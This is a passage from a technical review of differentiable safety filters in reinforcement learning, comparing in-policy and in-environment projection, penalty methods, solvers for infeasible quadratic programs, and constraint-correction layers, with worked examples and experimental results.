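This does not depend on u₁, so the critic is flat in that direction, and its gradient at (2, 0.9) is also (0, −0.4). The gradients match because a perfect in-environment critic satisfies Q_env(u) = Q(Φ(u)), where Φ is the filter, and differentiating this by the chain rule produces the filter's Jacobian. With perfect critics, the two designs therefore compute the same gradient wherever it exists, and any difference in training must come from the critics' errors.

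Markgraf and colleagues argue that such errors can help an in-environment filter. If the limit is 1 and the best action is 0, the true value rises as the action falls from 1 toward 0, but it is flat for proposals above 1. A neural network critic may smooth the corner at 1. If this smoothing is equivalent to averaging the value over nearby proposals with a standard deviation of 0.5, the critic's slope is about −0.23 at a proposal of 1.2 and −0.02 at 2, and both slopes correctly push the proposal inward. At 3 the slope is almost zero, so this kind of error helps only near the boundary, and other errors could push the proposal outward.

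An in-policy filter cannot benefit in this way. Its Jacobian multiplies the critic's slope, so the gradient in the missing direction stays at zero no matter how wrong the critic is.

To illustrate the problem, critics were fitted for a single state of a quadrotor, and the policy was then updated for 50 steps. With the filter in the environment, the proposals never entered the safe set, and even after projection they would have missed the best safe action. The proposals also failed to reach that action with the filter in the policy. In a state from a navigation task, the in-policy proposal got stuck at a corner of the safe set, where more than one constraint was active.

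### Equal optima and identical updates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values. Filtering any policy's proposals produces a safe policy with the same states and rewards. Conversely, any safe policy can serve as the proposing policy, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. Training may still lead the two designs to different policies.

For some algorithms, training is identical too. The lemma covers algorithms that use a random policy and a critic that scores only states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). They estimate the advantage from the observed rewards and the critic's values for the visited states, so the estimate is the same whether the record contains the proposal or the safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* had shown that the rest of the gradient is the derivative of the proposal's log-probability.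 With the same starting weights and random samples, every update is therefore the same in both designs.

The lemma does not apply to TD3, because TD3's critic estimates the value of state-action pairs and TD3 updates its policy using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The dispute over in-policy filters is therefore mainly about deterministic policies.

### Penalties for using the filter

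The usual remedy for an in-environment filter is to subtract the distance penalty, with a weight w, from the reward:

h = w‖u − ũ‖²

The critic then learns that proposals farther outside the safe set are worse, so it is no longer flat there.

A reward penalty does not fix the gradient through an in-policy filter, because the critic scores safe actions and its gradient must still pass through the filter's Jacobian, J. One alternative is to add the distance penalty directly to the policy's training loss for each sample. This term acts only until the proposal reaches the boundary, and it covers only the current step.

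Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that scores proposals by the total of present and future penalties, with later ones counting for less. The policy's gradient becomes

∇Q(ũ) · J · ∂u/∂θ − ∇Q_pen(u) · ∂u/∂θ

The second term does not contain J, and unlike the per-sample loss, it can move a proposal that is already safe. Suppose an action of 0.9 is within the limit now but brings the system to a state where the policy's next proposal is 0.5 over the limit. With w = 1, the penalty at the next step is 0.25. The per-sample loss for the current action is zero, but the penalty critic's estimate for that action includes almost all of the 0.25, which can push the policy farther inside the safe set.

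Penalizing use of the filter does not have to lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes the best safe action itself gets the full reward without a penalty. But a network that cannot match the boundary of the safe set in every state, or a stochastic policy that sometimes samples actions beyond it, may have to give up reward to use the filter less.

### Four tasks with a deterministic policy

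The experiments covered four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. Markgraf and colleagues trained each method seven times and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and tuned the algorithms' other settings without a filter.

The table gives the average returns with TD3. For methods with a penalty, it uses the weight with the highest average.

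| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, the in-policy filter did slightly better than the in-environment filter on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several of its runs failed to converge. The in-environment filter had no such failures. One would expect this if critic errors soften the flat region but cannot restore a direction that the Jacobian has removed. On the pendulum, the policy trained with the in-policy filter needed it only about four times per episode, which may explain the good result there.

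Both repairs improved the in-policy filter on all four tasks. The penalty critic did best on the balancing and energy tasks, and the distance loss did best on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this difference to where the best actions lie. Balancing keeps the system well inside its safe region, so it helps to push proposals past the boundary into the interior. In navigation, the shortest path around an obstacle runs close to it, so the best action is often on the boundary, where the distance loss stops pushing.

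In their statistical tests, at least one repaired in-policy version matched or beat the in-environment filter with a reward penalty on every task. The comparison slightly favors the in-policy side because it had two repairs with four weights each, while the other side had one. The standard deviations in the table's data range from about 5 to 23 points, so the quadrotor scores of −42.8 and −44.3 are effectively equal.

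The reward penalty was unreliable. On the pendulum and energy tasks, it lowered the average return at every weight. With a weight of 1 or 2 on the energy task, the policy never needed the filter, but its return was lower, apparently because it had become too cautious. On navigation, a weight of 2 lowered the return to −48.1 and increased the number of interventions.

The penalty critic adds almost the same term to the policy's gradient, but it worked well on the pendulum at every weight. It keeps the task reward and the penalty in separate networks, which may make both easier to learn. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the Jacobian.

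### Random policies still needed help

With A2C, the two designs produced identical results, as the lemma implies. But the filter still did harm when there was no penalty. The average return on the pendulum was −177, and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25. The distance loss, with a weight of 2 and applied to the center of the policy's distribution, raised it to about −7.

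The quadrotor results also improved, from −66 to −50 with a reward penalty, while the gain on the energy task was slight. On navigation, every penalty lowered the average return. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the design on that task, since plain A2C, with no gradient passing through the filter, scored −19.5, better than any version of TD3.

### Small tasks and slow layers

The physical systems in these four tasks have at most six state variables, and the actions have only one or two components, so a single active constraint removes half or all of the gradient. In a robot with dozens of motors, it would remove a much smaller share, but many more constraints could be active at once, so it is unclear from these results which design would do better there.

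All the safe sets were convex and built from known models of the systems with bounded disturbances. If a safe set has separate pieces, the nearest safe action can jump from one to another, and the Jacobian doesn't capture the jump. If the model is wrong, an in-policy filter also computes gradients from the wrong constraints, whereas an in-environment critic would at least learn from the real system's rewards.

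Training also took about 3.6 times as long with the in-policy filter on the navigation task and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks. The experiments used cvxpylayers, which is much slower than newer packages. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer packages to narrow the gap, but part of the slowdown comes from the design itself. An in-environment filter solves one projection each time the system acts. An in-policy filter must also project the next action for every sample in a training batch, and project and differentiate the current proposals during each policy update. With a batch of 100 and one update per action, the in-policy filter solves more than 100 projections for each one the in-environment filter solves.

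## Do the fixes keep the hard constraint?

A fix that lets unsafe actions through defeats the purpose of a safety filter, even if it helps training. If a fix changes only the backward pass, the output stays exact because the forward pass still solves the original problem. Changing the forward pass can move the output off the exact solution, either into the feasible set or out of it.

### Where each fix approximates

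| Fix | Output during training | Output at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed or substitute gradient, surrogate loss, distance penalty in the loss | Within the limits, up to solver tolerance | Same |
| Log barrier or soft radial map | Strictly inside the limits | Same, or up to solver tolerance if an exact filter replaces it |
| Randomly shifted limits | Can violate a limit by up to the largest shift | Up to solver tolerance without the shifts |
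| Violations allowed at a squared price | Slightly outside whenever a limit is active | Same, unless hard limits return |
| Violations allowed at a linear price | Within the limits if a safe output exists and the price is high enough | Same |
| Fixed number of correction steps | Can violate limits | Same, though more steps usually help |

The first row includes Lagrangian Proximal Gradient Descent, local smoothing and the relaxed derivatives of Arrizabalaga and colleagues.

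The margin in the second row does not apply to equality constraints. It can also be missing when a solver stops early, because many interior-point solvers start from a point that violates the constraints and satisfy them only as they converge.

The average of solutions over random perturbations is guaranteed to satisfy the hard constraint only if the feasible set is convex. If half of the perturbed plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can run through it.

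### Solver tolerance

When a constraint is active, the exact solution is on the boundary, so any outward numerical error violates the constraint. For the filter with a limit of 1, a solver with an error of 10⁻⁶ may return 1.000001. A designer who knows a bound on the error can prevent this by tightening the limit by that amount. This works for inequalities as long as the tightened set is not empty, but it cannot work for equalities.

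The error bound has to be in physical units. Many solvers use relative tolerances, and a relative tolerance of 10⁻³ on a force limit of 1,000 newtons allows an error of 1 newton. Reported feasibility rates also depend on a tolerance. Aebersold and colleagues typically count an output as feasible if every violation is below 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, so a rate of 100% still allows violations below that threshold.

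Controllers with a deadline may have to stop the solver before it converges. Stopping early also makes implicit differentiation unreliable, and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* warns that the task gradient can then work against the unfinished correction.

### When no safe output exists

Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s and is 9 m from a wall. To stop in time, it must slow down at no less than 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 m/s², but its brakes can provide at most 6 m/s². A filter that requires a deceleration u with u ≥ 8 and u ≤ 6 has no solution, so it has no derivative. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a filter in this case returns no input at all.

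Control engineers try to rule out such states with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is nonnegative in the states they want to stay in. The filter permits only actions under which h does not fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may not fall once it reaches zero. The function h is valid only if every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action within the actuators' limits. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, v²/12. At 12 m/s, h reaches zero 12 m from the wall, where full braking can still stop the car. At 9 m, h is −3, so a filter using it would have intervened earlier.

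Finding a valid h is the hard part, according to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that the formal guarantees of such filters generally assume unlimited actuation, and that real input limits can make the problem infeasible. Designers therefore often let the filter violate the safety constraint but penalize the violation.

### Squared and linear prices

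Let the filter with a limit of 1 exceed it by an amount s at a squared price:

minimize ½(z − u)² + s²/(2γ) subject to z − 1 ≤ s

For a proposal u above 1, the violation is

s = γ(u − 1)/(1 + γ)

With γ = 0.01, a proposal of 2 gives an output of about 1.01, and a proposal of 11 gives about 1.1. Both outputs violate the limit even though safe outputs exist. A larger penalty shrinks the violation but never removes it. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out, a positive violation is not a reliable sign that the hard problem was infeasible.

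A squared penalty also restores some of the gradient, but only by letting the output exceed the limit, whereas a barrier keeps the output inside it. The derivative of the output with respect to the proposal is γ/(1 + γ), which is also the fraction of the excess that remains as a violation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses several learned estimates of risk and lowers the penalty for violations where they disagree more, so its filter allows larger violations there. In the example above, a standard deviation of 1 between the estimates leaves 1% of the excess, but a standard deviation of 10 leaves half of it. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable estimates, but it makes a given limit weakest in the states where the estimates disagree most.

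A linear penalty, ρs, can enforce the limit exactly. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (Le, Xie and Mangharam, 2025) uses the classical result that the relaxed and original solutions coincide if the original problem is feasible and ρ exceeds the size of its multipliers. In the filter, the multiplier is u − 1. With ρ = 5, every proposal between 1 and 6 gives exactly 1, but a proposal of 8 gives 3. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on the proposals to choose a large enough ρ. Where the linear penalty enforces the limit exactly, it also brings back the exact derivative, including its zeros.

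If no feasible point exists, they prove that a large enough linear penalty on violations selects the point with the best objective among those with the smallest total violation. Training can then continue, but the output can still be unsafe. In one of their experiments, a network chose which side of each of three obstacles a robot should pass, and a quadratic program then planned the path. Some choices left no valid path, even though the full problem had a solution. When the network was trained only to copy the optimal choices, 71.7% of the test plans violated constraints. Adding the plan's objective value and its violations to the loss reduced this to 8%.

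### Elastic ODYN

Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *ELASTIC ODYN*, build a solver and a differentiable layer around the squared price. At the solution, each relaxed constraint satisfies

violation = γ × multiplier

A constraint that pushes harder on the solution therefore gives way by more. With A for the gradients of the active relaxed constraints and μ for their multipliers, the linear system for the derivatives becomes

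Q dz + Aᵀ dμ = −dq

A dz − γ dμ = db

The only change from the ordinary system is the term −γ dμ. Like the similar term that Zuliani and colleagues add, it keeps the matrix invertible when constraints repeat. If Q is positive definite, the matrix also stays invertible when constraints contradict each other.

The solver raises the penalty on violations as long as they keep shrinking. When constraints conflict, it settles near the point with the smallest sum of squared violations. For the car, relaxing both requirements gives a deceleration of about 7, which the brakes cannot deliver. Users can instead keep the brake limit hard and relax only the safety requirement. The filter then brakes at 6, and the car hits the wall at 6 m/s instead of 12.

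The relaxed multipliers mostly reflect the penalty on constraint violations, so they can't be used as physical quantities such as contact forces. To recover usable multipliers, the solver shifts each limit by the amount it was violated and solves the resulting hard-constrained problem. This took one to ten extra iterations in five deliberately infeasible tests.

On the Maros–Meszaros problems, relaxation helped the solver much less when the constraints had to be met more accurately. It reduced the failure rate from 15.5% to 3.9% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but only from 16.5% to 15.5% at 10⁻⁹. The relaxed version of Gurobi failed on 7.8% of the problems at 10⁻⁹.

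The layer's gradients agreed with finite differences to within an average relative error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, on both feasible and infeasible problems. The comparison left out perturbations that changed the active set, so it does not test the gradients at kinks. It also checked the gradients against the relaxed problem, whose derivative differs slightly from the original's.

In a walking task, the relaxed solver found usable motions where hard-constrained versions stalled, but it allowed small constraint violations, such as feet slightly penetrating the ground. These may be harmless in planning, but a similar violation in a filter that keeps a robot arm away from a person would be a safety failure. All the experiments were simulated.

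### QPLayer

*Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier layer, QPLayer, that separates feasibility from the objective instead of trading one against the other. QPLayer first finds the smallest shift of the limits, measured by its sum of squares, that makes the problem feasible, then optimizes the objective under the shifted limits. An augmented Lagrangian method, which combines penalties with repeated multiplier updates, does both in one run.

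If the problem is feasible, QPLayer's shift is zero and its solution is exact. For the filter with a proposal of 2, QPLayer returns 1 with a derivative of 0, while the squared penalty with γ = 0.01 returns about 1.01 with a derivative of about 0.01. QPLayer is safer for feasible problems, but it does not fix the zero gradient.

QPLayer's derivative has weaker theoretical support. When the constraints conflict, the linear system can be singular, a case the standard implicit function theorem does not cover. QPLayer therefore takes a least-squares solution, which its developers call an extended conservative Jacobian. They have not proved that the chain rule holds for it in general.

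In their main test of infeasible training, the layer learned a matrix A for Sudoku under the constraint Ax = 1, and some values of A left no solution. With the shift added to the training loss, the violation became very small after about one epoch. A version built on OptNet stalled at a violation of around 10⁻³ and took about 20 times as long per batch. In this layer, only the objective depended on the puzzle, so checking A once after training can establish that a solution exists for every puzzle. A safety filter's limits usually change with the state, so a check in one state doesn't establish that a solution exists in the next.

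Papatheodorou and colleagues compared their own layer with QPLayer by estimating a four-legged robot's mass, center of mass, friction and force limit from 36 force measurements. Their layer had much more accurate gradients, but it converged at a similar rate to QPLayer and its final estimates were only slightly better. To relax only the balance equations, they added the violations to QPLayer's problem as extra variables. This made the problem feasible, so the comparison did not test QPLayer's own way of handling infeasibility.

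### What a gradient means when the problem is infeasible

A gradient computed at an infeasible problem describes how the compromise solution changes, which may have little to do with safety. Suppose the car's filter relaxes only the safety requirement. The output is 6 whether safety requires a deceleration of 8 or 9, so the output's derivative with respect to the requirement is zero. But the violation rises from 2 to 3, so a loss that includes the violation has a nonzero gradient.

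If the network predicts the safety requirement, training on that gradient can teach it to predict 6 instead of 8, which reduces the calculated violation even though the car still hits the wall. Learning the constraint made sense for Sudoku because correct solutions showed whether the learned rules worked. In a safety filter, the requirement should stay fixed or be checked separately against the real system.

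The car needs to brake earlier. The policy can learn this from a gradient that passes back through a simulation to earlier actions, or from a critic that learns to predict later violations. It cannot learn this from the gradient of the current filter alone, because no current action is safe.

### Correcting nonlinear constraints step by step

Exact projection onto a set with curved, nonconvex constraints may be too slow, so some layers apply a fixed number of corrections to the network's output instead. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace the constraints with linear approximations at the current point y and then take the step

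−Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

where J is the Jacobian of the constraints, r(y) lists the violations, and ε > 0 damps the step. J also includes constraints that are already satisfied, which discourages the step from breaking them.

For the single limit y ≤ 1 with ε = 1, each step halves the violation. An output that starts at 2 is about 1.001 after ten steps and 1.000001 after twenty, but it always stays slightly above the limit. The derivative with respect to the starting point also halves at every step, so tighter enforcement again leaves a smaller gradient.

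The convergence theorem covers general nonlinear constraints under these conditions:

- A feasible point exists.
- V, half the sum of squared violations, has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L, and the damping ε is larger than L/2.
- The constraint values change at a bounded rate.
- V satisfies ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some μ > 0, so its gradient cannot vanish while a violation remains.

V then shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The last condition can fail when the constraint is to avoid an obstacle. For example, if a point must stay outside the unit circle, written as y₁² + y₂² ≥ 1, the gradient at the center is zero even though the violation there is 1, so a correction that starts at the center never moves.

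In the experiment, each method planned ten steps for a wheeled robot that had to avoid an elliptical obstacle. The HardNet++ layer used 500 corrections. The comparison also included DC3 and a network trained with penalties alone. DC3 computes some variables from the equality constraints and takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. The table gives the largest violations over 100 starting points.

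| Constraint | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dynamics | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ came closest to the optimal cost, with an average gap of 1.4% compared with 13.6% for DC3. Its obstacle violation was small, placing the robot about 0.3% too close to the obstacle's center. The violation of the dynamics may matter more, because the robot cannot follow the planned path exactly and may not clear the obstacle even when the plan does.

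The theorem also gives the number of steps needed for a chosen tolerance, if the designer knows its constants. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) presents a faster version that ignores inequalities far from their limits. On a power grid with 118 nodes, it took 6.1 milliseconds per problem instead of 34.4, with similar violations. The strongest assumptions do not directly cover the power grid problem, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The faster version selects constraints for a whole batch at once, so the same input can give different outputs in different batches. A safety test should therefore use the batch size planned for deployment.

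Training through many corrections can also leave the network dependent on them. Aebersold and colleagues point out that once the corrections remove the violations, a penalty on violations in the corrected output no longer affects the network. They train with one correction step instead, without backpropagating through it, and increase the penalty on constraints that the step fails to repair. At test time they allow up to ten steps. On a benchmark with only one feasible point per input, their method met the tolerance on every sample, while FSNet, which trains through repeated gradient steps, met it on 51%.

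### Twenty steps toward a safe action

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already shown why the number of corrections matters. It trained a critic to estimate future safety costs. Its Unrolling Safety Layer then took gradient steps on the proposed action until the estimated cost was low enough or it had taken 20 steps.

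Each step changed any component of the action by at most 0.05, so 20 steps could change a component by at most 1. If the policy proposes 1 and only actions below −0.2 are safe, the layer stops at 0 and sends an unsafe action to the system. More steps would help in this example, but in general the steps are not guaranteed to converge to a safe action.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. An unconstrained policy broke the limit on 95% of steps, and adding the correction reduced this to 39%. Training the policy with a penalty on predicted costs alone reduced it to 5%, and combining the penalty with the correction reduced it to 0.6%. The correction worked well only when the policy already proposed nearly safe actions. The critic also had to learn from unsafe experience, so the method gave no guarantee during training.

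### The constraint as written

Even an exact solver enforces only the constraint it is given. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.4 m/s, its speed limit is 1.5 m/s, and the filter's model predicts that an action u adds 0.1u to its speed, so the filter allows u = 1. If the action really adds 0.2u, the robot reaches 1.6 m/s even though the solver's error is zero.

Designers can tighten the constraint by a margin for model error, but training can make that margin too small. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) fitted approximately linear models to data from one policy and set margins that covered about 95% of the model errors. On policies trained later, coverage fell to as little as 3%. The actions in the original data varied too little, and one quadrotor model had the wrong sign for the effect of a motor. More varied data raised coverage on the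 quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

Their filter penalizes violations linearly, and its single-step guarantee holds only if the filter leaves no violation and the model error stays within the margin. The guarantee also covers only the encoded constraints. To avoid relying on the model, Kushwaha and Biron freeze the trained policy and test the whole system on new episodes, which gives a statistical bound on the probability of an unsafe episode under the tested conditions.

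On six control tasks, no episode violated a constraint that the filter protected. But the filter allowed speeding on up to 2.4% of steps in simulated running tasks, and a margin large enough to pass certification eliminated most of the return.
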